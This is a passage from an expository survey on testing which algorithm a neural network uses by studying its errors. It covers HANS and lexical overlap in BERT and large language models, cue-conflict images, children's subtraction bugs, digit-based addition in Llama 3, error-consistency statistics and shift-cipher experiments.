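Guessing cannot explain scores near zero. A network that guesses evenly between two labels would get 20 items in a row wrong about once in a million attempts, and each template has 1,000 items. A network that guesses evenly among the three original labels would get 67% of the non-entailed items right, because two of the labels count as correct. Something about the items must be consistently leading the networks to answer "entailment".

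Word overlap is the obvious cause, but the HANS results alone cannot establish this, because every pair in HANS has complete overlap. A network that answered "entailment" to any pair of short, simple sentences about doctors and lawyers would get the same scores. HANS lacks a control set of similar pairs in which the hypothesis contains a new word. McCoy and colleagues do cite separate evidence from Naik and colleagues (2018), who added "and true is true" to MNLI hypotheses, which reduces the overlap without changing the right answer. Those results also pointed to an overlap heuristic.

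### BERT's uneven errors

A model that strictly followed the lexical overlap heuristic would score 0% on every template where the heuristic gives the wrong answer. BERT scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object, but 39% on conjunctions, where, for example, "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" does not entail "The actor saw the doctor".

As with the lookahead rule, adding two accuracies shows whether BERT ignored word order on conjunctions. If it did, its accuracies on the entailed and non-entailed conjunctions would total 100%. They were 77% and 39%, a total of 116% with a sampling error of about 4 points, so BERT made some use of word order on conjunctions. On passives, its accuracies were 100% and 0%, which is what a network that ignores word order would score.

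The nesting of the heuristics doesn't explain the errors either. BERT did worse on the subsequence items than on the constituent items, although the constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the subsequence items may be harder, or that BERT follows a broad heuristic and has learned exceptions to it. An overlap heuristic with exceptions would be a reasonable candidate once someone listed the exceptions.

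BERT may still be able to tell subjects from objects despite scoring 0% on swaps. McCoy and colleagues point to its good results on subject–verb agreement, a task that requires that distinction. When they retrained all four networks on MNLI with 30,000 HANS-like examples added, the networks did very well on HANS, except that DA still failed where word order was essential.

Retraining may have replaced one heuristic with another. When McCoy and colleagues withheld some templates from the added data, BERT got 100% on swaps it had never trained on. But its accuracy fell from 98% to 20% on the inference from "The athlete who the judges saw called the manager" to "The judges saw the athlete".

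### A hundred runs of the same training

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's development set. On HANS, the runs' scores differed widely, especially on the templates where the lexical overlap heuristic gives the wrong answer. The table compares their scores, in per cent, with those of the single run in the original HANS study.

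| Template | Premise / hypothesis | Original run | Lowest of 100 | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | The senators mentioned the artist. / The artist mentioned the senators. | 0 | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| Preposition | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. / The doctors saw the manager. | 25 | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. / The banker called the tourists. | 18 | 9 | 33 | 67 |
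| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. / The presidents saw the tourists. | 39 | 12 | 45 | 72 |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. / The senators helped the managers. | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Accuracy varied on four templates, while every run failed on passives. One candidate that seems to fit is an ordered version of lexical overlap, which answers "entailment" only if the hypothesis's words appear in the premise in the same order, with gaps allowed. This rule gets the four templates right because they break the order, but it gets the passive template wrong because the order is kept.

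The entailed passives in HANS rule this candidate out. "The authors were supported by the tourists" implies "The tourists supported the authors", but the two nouns are in reverse order, so the rule would label the pair as not entailed. All 100 runs got at least 99% of these items right. The non-entailed half of HANS alone would not have ruled out the candidate.

The variation also means that a network from one training run may use a candidate algorithm that was ruled out for a network from another run of the same training. Testing a few runs offers only partial protection, because if one run in ten behaves differently, a sample of three will miss it 73% of the time.

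*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes work by Juneja and colleagues (2022), who found that the runs that did well on lexical overlap and those that failed lie in separate low-error regions of weight space. This suggests that training had settled on different solutions. Results have still varied between runs when researchers tried to remove the heuristic. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT with ordinary training averaged 9.5% on the non-entailed lexical-overlap items, with a spread of 9.8 points. A method that finds such shortcuts and trains the network to avoid them raised the average to 54%, but with a spread of 19 points over three runs.

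### Larger language models on HANS

In 2023, Mueller and colleagues tested larger models on 300 entailed and 300 non-entailed HANS items, with eight MNLI examples in the prompt. GPT-4 got 97% of the entailed items and 64% of the non-entailed items right. If it had relied on overlap alone, these scores would add up to about 100%, because overlap doesn't distinguish the two sets. They add up to 161%, so GPT-4 used more than overlap, although it still leaned towards "entailment". Google's PaLM scored 98% and 60%.

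The scores depended heavily on the prompt. When an early version of GPT-3 answered directly, it scored 56% on entailed items and 82% on non-entailed items. When the prompt had it analyse the grammar first, it scored 99% and 2%, as a strict overlap heuristic would. A result that rules out an algorithm therefore applies only to the network and the way of prompting that were tested. With the same grammar prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8% and 9%. An overlap heuristic can't explain these scores, because it would get the entailed items right. A likelier explanation is that most outputs were not usable answers, which an experimenter can check by reading them.

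*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) also found that large models favoured "entailment" on items of all three kinds. They did best on lexical overlap and worst on constituents, where Gemini-Pro's accuracy was 47.2%, compared with 76.2% on standard items. A score so close to chance gives little evidence of which procedure the model used.

There is little evidence on newer models. *Lost in Inference* (2024) found that, apart from the GPT-3 paper, none of the papers introducing large language models reported results on an inference benchmark. Recent work with HANS often uses smaller or older networks. For example, *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) uses HANS to look for blind spots in Llama-2-7B after training on MNLI.

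The closest recent test of more capable models, *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), separates whether an argument is valid from whether its conclusion is believable. Six models judged validity correctly more than 95% of the time, and the average over all the models was 81.7%. The top six models' scores rule out judging by believability alone, but the test does not measure reliance on word overlap. HANS has been public since 2019, so current models may have trained on it, and researchers would need new templates to interpret a high score.

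### Letting the candidates select the inputs

McCoy and colleagues could write templates because their candidates were simple rules. When the candidates are themselves neural networks, nobody knows in advance which inputs they disagree on. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) used a computer search to find such inputs. Their candidates were image-recognition networks and the system under study was human vision, but the method does not depend on either choice.

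Suppose the search needs an image that network A recognises as a 7 and network B as a 3. Let A(7) be the probability that A gives to the image containing a 7, and so on. The image's controversiality is

min { A(7), 1 − A(3), B(3), 1 − B(7) }

For example, if A(7) = 0.95, A(3) = 0.10, B(3) = 0.90 and B(7) = 0.20, the score is 0.80. Because the score is a minimum, it is high only if both networks are confident and they disagree. The search starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise the score. Golan and colleagues accepted images that reached 0.75. Whatever a person sees in such an image, at least one of the networks has predicted that person's judgement wrongly.

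"Controversial stimuli: Pitting neural networks against each other as models of human cognition" compared nine networks trained on handwritten digits, using 720 images designed to make networks disagree, 100 ordinary images and 30 observers. A network that models what each digit looks like predicted people's judgements best overall. Networks trained only to assign labels did worse, and pairs of them often confidently assigned different digits to images that looked meaningless to people. On the ordinary images, however, these networks predicted people's judgements better than the network that did best overall. In a second experiment, with seven networks and small photographs of objects, a network that combines the two kinds of training did best. No network in either experiment matched people's judgements as well as people matched one another.

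In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) asked 100 people which of two sentences they were more likely to encounter, and compared the answers with the predictions of nine language models. On random pairs of eight-word sentences from Reddit, the models did not differ significantly in accuracy. On pairs chosen because two models disagreed, many differences appeared, and GPT-2 and RoBERTa predicted the answers best. Sentences constructed to maximise disagreement separated the models further, and the accuracy of the weakest fell far below 50%.

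These scores below 50% are less informative than those on HANS. When two models disagree about a pair, exactly one matches the person's choice, so their accuracies on such pairs add up to 100%. A low score shows that a model matched people's choices less often than the models it was compared with, and it could rise if those models were worse.

For every two networks, ten digits give 90 ordered pairs of classes to search, but 1,000 classes give 999,000, so researchers would have to sample them. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte used only one trained copy of each network, and the hundred BERT runs show how much copies can differ. Images built from noise are also very unlike the training images, so failing on them doesn't count against a candidate that covers only ordinary images.

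### Cue-conflict images

Another way to make candidates disagree is to combine two cues that point to different answers. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, did this for convolutional networks, the standard image-recognition networks of the time. The two candidates were that these networks recognise objects by shape and that they rely on texture. They made 1,280 images, such as a cat with elephant skin, using a program that repaints one image in the style of another. They used only source images that all four of their networks classified correctly.

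Among answers that matched either cue, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used network, chose it 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks chose it between 17.2% and 42.9% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues then retrained ResNet-50 on images repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless for the task. The retrained network chose the shape 81% of the time, so the architecture does not make a texture preference inevitable.

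These results count against recognition by shape only if the shape is still clear after the repainting. Checking the source images does not guarantee that it will be. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) notes that the repainting covers the background as well as the object. When the experimenters replaced the background with white and gradually restored it, ResNet-50's preference for texture rose in proportion. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as retraining on repainted images did.

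Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that the texture images also contained colours and pieces of outline, and that people answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape. They instead removed one cue at a time. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces. They conclude that ResNet-50 relies mainly on local shape. However, by their own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture while shuffling left only 18% of the shape, so the comparison understates how much texture matters.

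The scoring also has problems. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same shape score as one that identifies them in 80% and 20%. The standard scoring also considers only a few of the labels a network can give. When Kim and colleagues allowed all of them, convolutional networks named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%, so most answers matched neither cue.

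People also had trouble with the images. Their agreement was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They may therefore have strongly preferred shape partly because they could not identify some textures. Kim and colleagues propose a benchmark with clearer cues, which raises agreement to 0.98 for shapes and 0.80 for textures. However, it measures how well a network recognises each cue separately, so it doesn't directly test which cue prevails when the two conflict.

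## Reading the pattern of wrong answers

Each HANS item has two possible answers, so if we know an answer is wrong, we also know which answer the model gave. An arithmetic problem has hundreds of possible wrong answers, so the specific wrong answer can distinguish between candidate algorithms when a right answer, or knowing only that the answer was wrong, would not.

### Bugs in children's subtraction

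Education researchers applied this in the 1970s. John Seely Brown and Richard Burton's BUGGY system (1978) treats a pupil's subtraction errors as the output of a faulty procedure, usually the correct one with a small change. They called these faults bugs. In *Repair Theory* (1980), Brown and VanLehn attribute a bug to a pupil only if it reproduces all of the pupil's answers on a test, including the correct ones.

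The table shows part of one pupil's work from *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition* (VanLehn, 1983) and adds the answers that two faulty subtraction procedures give. Borrow-Across-Zero omits the step that changes a zero to a nine when a borrow passes over it. The other procedure never borrows and always subtracts the smaller digit in a column from the larger.

| Problem | Correct | Borrow-Across-Zero | Smaller from larger | Pupil |
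|---|---|---|---|---|
| 306 − 138 | 168 | 78 | 232 | 78 |
| 702 − 11 | 691 | 691 | 711 | 691 |
| 3005 − 28 | 2977 | 1087 | 3023 | 1087 |
| 7002 − 239 | 6763 | 4873 | 7237 | 4873 |
| 34 − 14 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| 251 − 47 | 204 | 204 | 216 | 244 |

In 306 − 138, the pupil has to borrow for the units column. The pupil skips the zero, reduces the 3 to 2, and computes 16 − 8 = 8. The tens column still has its zero, so the pupil borrows from the hundreds again, which reduces the 2 to 1 and gives 10 − 3 = 7. The hundreds column is now 1 − 1, so the answer is 78.

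Both faulty procedures give wrong answers to this problem, to 3005 − 28 and to 7002 − 239, so only the digits of those answers show which procedure the pupil might be following.

Borrow-Across-Zero does not explain the last two rows. VanLehn attributes them to another bug, in which the pupil writes the digit itself when the top and bottom digits are equal, so 4 − 4 gives 4. As stated, this bug conflicts with the first row, where the hundreds column ends as 1 − 1 and a pupil with both bugs should write 178. The second bug needs an exception, perhaps for the leftmost column, and nobody could have noticed this from the number of errors alone.

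Adding bugs and exceptions also makes it easier to match a pupil's test answers by accident. Burton's later program, Debuggy, found 76 kinds of subtraction bug in the work of thousands of pupils, and these can be combined into 2,850 pairs. Brown and VanLehn left nine extra conditions out of their theory of where bugs come from for a similar reason. The conditions raised the number of bugs the theory could generate from 22 to 43, out of 89 known at the time, but a theory with that much freedom could be adjusted to fit almost anything.

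According to Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, programs that diagnose subtraction errors failed to explain the errors of about half of the children they analysed.

### Bugs that change during a test

Brown and VanLehn had assumed that a bug would be as stable as the rest of a pupil's procedure, and they describe reacting to the first contrary data with "shock and disbelief". VanLehn (1987), in *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning*, reproduces a test in which one pupil switched between three ways of borrowing. The pupil added a ten without taking it from another column on three early problems, took it from the correct column on the next two borrowing problems, and took it from the leftmost column on seven later ones. The last method gives 166 for 365 − 109 instead of 256.

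VanLehn proposes that the pupil had one stable but incomplete procedure. Textbooks introduced borrowing with two-column problems, in which the next column to the left is also the leftmost. In longer problems these are different columns, so the pupil gets stuck and improvises. Because the improvisations vary while the gap in the procedure stays the same, no single bug fits the answers on this test, but a candidate that specifies the gap and the possible improvisations does.

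A network may handle different problems in different ways, even though its weights do not change during a test. Gemini Pro may have done this on additions of different lengths. An experimenter who pools all the errors can miss such differences.

### Adding magnitudes or adding digits

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, used wrong answers to compare two candidate algorithms for addition in language models. The first represents each number as a single magnitude, adds the magnitudes, and converts the total to digits. Noise in the magnitudes should produce answers near the true sum. The second handles the digits separately, so a fault in one column should change the answer by a multiple of 1, 10 or 100. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, the magnitude candidate predicts errors such as 831 and 834, while the digit candidate also predicts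 823 and 633.

When Llama 3 8B was given 5,000 sums of seven numbers, all with totals between 0 and 1,000, most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of wrong answers had only one incorrect digit, often not the units digit.

The 80% figure does not separate the candidates by itself, because a magnitude candidate with a little noise would also produce mostly single-digit errors. For example, an answer that is too high by 2 has only the units digit wrong 80% of the time, since the tens digit changes only when the correct last digit is 8 or 9. The errors that are multiples of 10 and 100 count against the magnitude candidate. If the noise were small, such errors would be very rare, and if it were large and smooth, only about one error in ten would be a multiple of 10.

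These results rule out a magnitude candidate with smooth noise, but they do not show which digit-based procedure the network uses. The network could misread a digit in one of the seven numbers, lose part of a carry, or add correctly and then output the wrong digit. The last fault would always change exactly one digit of the answer. If the network replaced one number's tens digit with a random different digit, only about 63% of the wrong answers would differ from the correct one in a single digit, assuming that all tens digits are equally common in the answers. The rest would differ in more than one digit, as when 833 becomes 793. The sizes of the errors would also help distinguish these faults, since losing one unit of a carry changes the answer by exactly 10 or 100.

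The one-digit lookahead rule does not apply here, because Llama 3 writes any number below 1,000 as a single token. A stored table of answers is also implausible. Levy and Geva note that the model correctly answers about half of all sums of seven two-digit numbers, and there are around 10¹⁴ such problems.

GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, showed a similar pattern, though it had to be tested on sums of 15 numbers before it made enough errors to study. Most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10.

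### Comparing numbers that differ in one digit

Levy and Geva also asked Llama 3 8B which of two numbers below 1,000 was larger, using pairs that differ in one digit.

| Digit that differs | Pairs | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 4,491 | 259 | 6% |
| Tens | 4,491 | 140 | 3% |
| Hundreds | 4,410 | 356 | 8% |

A network that compares noisy magnitudes should make more errors comparing 121 with 122 than comparing 121 with 821. Its error rate should be highest when the units differ and lowest when the hundreds differ, but Llama 3 made the most errors when the hundreds differed. Adding a constant lapse rate would not explain this result, because it would raise the error rates for units, tens and hundreds by about the same amount and leave their order unchanged.

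The error rates differ across the three places, since the gap between 3% and 8% is about ten times its standard error, although Levy and Geva describe the errors as spread about equally. The digit candidate does not explain this difference either, unless it includes a reason why the model misjudges hundreds digits more often than tens.

### Looking for the digits inside the network

Levy and Geva tested the digit candidate internally by training probes on the activations for numbers up to 2,000, with 1,800 numbers for training and 200 for testing. Each probe placed one digit on a circle, with the ten possible digits evenly spaced, and a set of probes together gave the whole number. These probes recovered every digit for 91% of the test numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. Probes for other number bases mostly stayed below 20%.

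The result is more surprising for Llama 3 than for Mistral because Llama 3 receives 375 as a single token, and nothing in that token marks 3, 7 and 5 as parts. Mistral receives each digit separately.

A probe that placed the whole number on a single circle with 2,000 positions was right less than 1% of the time. This is weak evidence against the network representing magnitude, because the probe could fail even if the network encoded a good approximation of the value. Neighbouring positions on that circle are 0.18 degrees apart, compared with 36 degrees for decimal digits. Levy and Geva cite Zhu and colleagues (2024), whose linear probes gave estimates that correlated strongly with a number's value but were seldom exact.

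A probe can also find information that the network does not use. To test whether Llama 3 uses the digits it encodes, Levy and Geva edited its activations while it processed prompts such as "375 + 0 =". Reversing the part that encodes the tens digit should move that digit halfway round its circle, from 7 to 2, and change the output to 325. The edit produced exactly the intended number 15% of the time for hundreds, 10% for tens and 15% for units. A random number would match 0.1% of the time, so the digit representation does affect the output. But most edits failed, even though Levy and Geva had made the edited part 19 times larger. They suggest that the model may also represent the number in other ways, or that some information had moved elsewhere before the edit.

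The errors do not rule out a candidate that combines digits and magnitude by computing the last digit exactly and the rest of the total roughly. If the correct answer were 833 and the rough estimate were 841, the network would output 843, the number nearest its estimate that ends in 3, and the error would be exactly 10. This candidate predicts many errors of 10 and few of 100, whereas misread digits could produce errors of either size.

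The network may instead add magnitudes and go wrong only when it selects an output token. If its representations of 823 and 833 are similar because the numbers share digits, it may output one in place of the other.

More recent evidence also favours some role for magnitude. In 2026, Wen and colleagues fitted a noisy estimate to Qwen3-4B's errors that treats the lower columns of a sum as one graded quantity. This result concerns carries in a different model, so it does not settle how Llama 3 adds, but it makes it less plausible that Llama 3 uses only digits or only magnitude.

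### Measuring whether two systems err together

The methods so far compare a network's errors with a candidate's predictions. Researchers can also compare two systems directly, even when they have no candidate for either. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, propose error consistency, which measures how often two systems are right and wrong on the same inputs, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance:

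κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two systems agree on an input if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p and q and their errors are independent, the expected agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). For two systems with 90% accuracy, this is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If they actually agree on 94% of inputs, κ is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.67.

Each of these systems makes 100 errors on 1,000 inputs, and they share 70 of them, compared with the 10 expected by chance. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, when the accuracies are equal, κ is the probability that one system copies the other's result on an input, if it otherwise succeeds or fails independently.

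Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to images with conflicting shape and texture. CORnet-S, a network that was then a leading model of primate vision, had a κ of 0.71 with ResNet-50 but only about 0.07 with people. People had a κ of 0.33 with one another. The errors of CORnet-S therefore revealed a difference from people that its other scores had not. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very probably use different strategies.

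Unequal accuracy makes such a comparison harder to interpret. A system with 90% accuracy and one with 60% can agree on at most 70% of inputs, even if the worse system makes every error the better one makes. The agreement expected by chance is 58%, so κ cannot exceed 0.29. People were more accurate than the networks in these experiments, which could explain part of the gap.

Geirhos and colleagues call similar errors a necessary but not sufficient condition for similar strategies. But if two copies of an exact procedure made errors at random, equally often on every input, their κ would be zero. A low κ therefore rules out a shared algorithm only if the algorithm itself would have produced the errors.

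### Shared difficulty

A high κ can also arise without a shared algorithm, because some inputs are hard for almost any system. Suppose 143 of the 1,000 inputs are hard, and each system fails on 70% of these and on no others. Each then makes about 100 errors. If their failures on the hard inputs are independent, they share about 70 errors, and κ is again 0.67. The hard inputs could be blurred images, or sums with long carries that two different procedures both handle badly.

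Measuring agreement separately within groups of equally difficult inputs would remove much of this effect. In the example, κ among the hard inputs is zero. Such groups are difficult to find because researchers usually learn which inputs are hard from the errors of the systems they are comparing.

Comparing the wrong answers themselves gives further evidence. Error consistency ignores which wrong answer each model gives, so it counts two models as agreeing if one answers 823 and the other 633 when the correct answer is 833. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) criticises the measure for this and proposes an alternative, CAPA, which also uses the probabilities the models give to each answer.

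*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) separates two quantities: how often two models both fail when at least one does, and how often their wrong answers match when both fail. For example, if at least one model fails on 130 inputs and both fail on 70, the first quantity is 70/130, or 54%. If the models give the same wrong answer on 35 of those 70 inputs, the second is 50%.

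Matching wrong answers are common even among models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that every pair of models in one large dataset, when both failed, gave the same wrong answer more often than the 12.7% expected from random choice. These matches were more frequent between models that shared a developer or architecture, and between more accurate models.

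Some wrong answers to a multiple-choice question are usually more popular than others, and models may choose the same one for many different reasons. Tieman and Markou therefore use the wrong answers of the other 36 models in their study to estimate how often each pair would agree by chance. This adjusts for popular mistakes, but it also removes evidence of an algorithm that most of the models share.

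### How many trials error consistency needs

Early studies often reported κ without any measure of uncertainty. Klein and colleagues estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping. They draw many new samples of the same size from the tested inputs, allowing repeats within a sample, and recalculate κ for each. The middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. In their simulations with a true κ of 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 trials. For the two systems with 90% accuracy and a κ of 0.67, a standard approximation gives an interval of about 0.59 to 0.75 with 1,000 inputs. With 160 inputs, the number of line drawings that Geirhos and colleagues used, the interval is about 0.47 to 0.86.

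Klein and colleagues reanalysed a later comparison of 52 image-recognition models with people. They still found a gap between the models and people, but could not confirm many of the differences between models. On Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks models by their similarity to the brain, any of the top ten models could have been the second most consistent with people.

They recommend at least 1,000 trials per system and an accuracy of about 75%, with 90% as the upper limit. Accurate systems make few errors to compare, and in small samples κ tends to come out too low. More trials narrow the confidence interval but don't remove the effect of shared difficulty.

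### Errors that come from the test

Tokenisation, the division of text into tokens, is a common cause of error patterns unrelated to the algorithm under study. If a model writes a six-digit answer as two three-digit tokens and gets only the first token wrong, the error is a multiple of 1,000 whatever procedure it used. Levy and Geva's sums avoid this problem because each answer fits into one token. For longer numbers, an experimenter can compare models that divide digits differently, and should count errors that change only some of a token's digits separately from errors that change the whole token.

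Sampling temperature can also create errors. Temperature divides the logits before they become probabilities, so higher values make unlikely answers more common. If the logit for the correct answer is 2 higher than the logit for the only wrong answer, the network errs 12% of the time at temperature 1, 27% at temperature 2 and 2% at temperature 0.5. If the network always gives the answer with the highest logit, it never errs on this problem.

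Repeated sampling shows how stable an error is. A network that answers 823 five times out of five has a more systematic problem than one that answers 823 once and 833 four times. Tieman and Markou take five answers per question from each model and compare all of them, not just the most common. Sampling also lowers error consistency (κ), since two runs of the same network will not make exactly the same errors. An experimenter can measure κ between two runs of the network and use it as a reference point. Brain-Score similarly divides each model's κ with people by the κ between people.

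Mistakes in extracting a model's answers are easy to confuse with mistakes in its arithmetic. A program that extracts the last number from a reply may read "1,692" as 692, which looks like a lost thousands digit. If a length limit cuts off the output, 833 may become 83. Tieman and Markou keep separate records of wrong answers and answers that their program cannot read.

Missing answers matter for the same reason. There are 4,500 pairs of numbers below 1,000 that differ only in the hundreds digit, but Levy and Geva report results for 4,410 and do not explain why the other 90 are missing. The model's error rate on the hundreds digit would be 7.9% if it had got all 90 right and 9.9% if it had got them all wrong, so it would remain the highest of the three rates in either case.

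## Measuring how accuracy falls as problems get harder

A network's wrong answers can count for or against a candidate algorithm, and so can the problem size at which errors appear and how fast they increase beyond that size. Difficulty scaling is how accuracy or effort changes as problems increase in some measured property, such as the number of steps.

Each candidate algorithm has its own measure of how hard a problem is. For example, 999 + 1 has three carries and 1,234,123 + 2,345,612 has none, so a procedure that makes mistakes only on carries should do worse on the short sum. A procedure that sometimes misreads a column should do worse on the long sum, which has seven columns. A stored table should also do worse on the long sum, but only because that sum is rarer in text. The measure that best predicts a network's accuracy points to the algorithm the network uses.

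These measures tend to rise together. Longer sums usually have more carries and are rarer, so a drop in accuracy as sums get longer fits all three candidates. An experimenter needs problems on which one measure changes while the others stay the same, such as seven-column sums with different numbers of carries.

### The shapes of the curves

If a procedure has the same chance p of a slip at each of n steps and never corrects a slip, its accuracy is (1 − p)ⁿ, as in the example of GPT-4's letter counts. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange this formula to find the number of steps at which accuracy falls to a given level s, which is ln s / ln(1 − p). Accuracy falls to 50% after 69 steps if p is 1%, and after 693 steps if p is 0.1%.

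A procedure with a fixed capacity solves every problem up to its limit and does no better than chance beyond it. If a network has memorised answers instead, there is no particular slope to expect, because accuracy follows how often each problem occurred in the training text and can rise again at a problem size that happens to be common there.

*A model of errors in transformers* derives another curve from how transformers work. At each step, attention, the mechanism that weighs earlier tokens, also picks up a little from irrelevant ones. These small errors accumulate, and the output is wrong only when their total exceeds a threshold. If the errors can point in two independent directions, accuracy on a problem of length c is 1 − exp(−1 / (rc²)), where r measures the noise.

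The table below gives illustrative accuracies in per cent. The slip rate and the noise are set to give 50% accuracy at 100 steps, and the capacity is 100 steps.

| Steps | Compounding slips | Accumulating noise | Fixed capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 71 | 94 | 100 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 200 | 25 | 16 | 0 |
| 400 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

The slip and noise curves differ most on short problems, which experimenters may skip because models do well on them. *A model of errors in transformers* reports that a constant slip rate fits its data poorly, while the noise curve fits nearly all of its combinations of eight tasks and three models. However, a capacity limit that varied from problem to problem would also produce a plateau followed by a gradual fall, so the shape of a curve alone seldom identifies an algorithm.

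The slip rate may also change during a task. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Qwen3-32B was almost always right on the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained an error. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the conversation to control what share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. The effect persisted when the prompt had models write out their steps, but disappeared in the versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering.

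A poor fit to (1 − p)ⁿ therefore doesn't exclude a step-by-step procedure. The experimenter can instead measure the accuracy of each step after a history without errors. The same study also shows that the number of steps a model can complete reliably depends on the model and the prompt. When answering directly, even very large models could not reliably add more than six numbers from the dictionary in one turn. With written reasoning, GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, which corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps if errors compound at a constant rate.

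### Shift ciphers

A shift cipher replaces every letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW, and decoding moves each letter back three places. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, chose this task because it lets them separate the effect of the number of steps from the effect of how common a shift is. Decoding a shift of 13 takes 13 steps in either direction, but it is by far the most common shift online, where people use it to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions.

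They considered four processes, which can also occur in combination:

- **Symbolic reasoning** applies the rule exactly and is always right.
- **Noisy reasoning** moves through the alphabet one letter at a time, with some chance of a slip at each step. It may only move backward, or it may take the shorter way round.
- **Memorisation** works for shifts that are common in the training text.
- **Probabilistic reasoning** favours likely words, so accuracy depends on the answer as well as the shift.

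In an illustrative case with a seven-letter word and a 1% chance of a slip per step, shift 3 takes 21 steps and gives an accuracy of 0.99²¹, or 0.81. Shift 13 takes 91 steps and gives 0.40. At shift 23, a model that only moves backward needs 161 steps and has an accuracy of 0.20, whereas one that can move three letters forward instead needs 21 steps and has an accuracy of 0.81. Accuracy at shift 23 can therefore distinguish these two kinds of noisy reasoning. Shift 13 is useful for distinguishing noisy reasoning from memorisation, because noisy reasoning should do badly at that shift and memorisation should do best there.

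Prabhakar and colleagues built seven-letter strings from one three-letter token and one four-letter token, so that differences in tokenisation could not affect the results. They sorted the strings into five groups by the probability that GPT-2, an older language model, assigned to them. The most likely group contained words such as "mariner", and the least likely contained strings such as "xcbrouw". They encoded 100 strings from each group with each of the 25 shifts, making 12,500 problems.

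Without written steps, GPT-4 had zero accuracy on shift ciphers for most shift sizes. When the prompt had it decode one letter per line, its average accuracy rose to 32%. It was nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, so it could do the subtraction. However, its errors on letters rule out symbolic reasoning without noise.

GPT-4's accuracy at decoding shift ciphers fell from shift 1 to shift 12, jumped at shift 13, and rose again between shifts 20 and 25. Noisy reasoning that only shifts letters backward does not predict the final rise. Noisy reasoning that can shift letters in either direction predicts the lowest accuracy at shift 13, where GPT-4 had a peak. Accuracy also depended on how likely the answer was. At shift 13, GPT-4 decoded 70% of the most likely words and 26% of the least likely strings. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B showed similar trends.

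To separate these influences, Prabhakar and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of a correct answer from several variables at once. The variables were the probabilities of the encoded and decoded strings, the frequency of the shift in a large collection of web text, the shift itself, and the number of steps by the shorter route. All except the probability of the encoded string had a significant effect, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁵. These p-values somewhat overstate the certainty, because the 12,500 answers come from only 500 strings. The regression shows that no single one of these influences accounts for the results, but it does not test the slip formula.

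The wrong letters support the idea that GPT-4 moves in both directions. At shift 20, it can decode W to C by going back 20 letters or forward 6. If it goes back 6 instead, it gets Q. For shifts 20 to 23, the letters GPT-4 wrote clustered at the correct answer and at the letter reached by moving the shorter distance in the wrong direction.

Even so, GPT-4 may be looking up answers in a table rather than counting through the alphabet. The table would need only 650 entries, one for each combination of letter and shift. Its entries for neighbouring letters might be the most reliable, because people often write about which letter comes before or after another. Such a table would produce the same fall and rise in accuracy as counting in both directions. It would also explain some of the confusion between directions if the entries for "six before" and "six after" were similar.

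### Where the peak at shift 13 comes from

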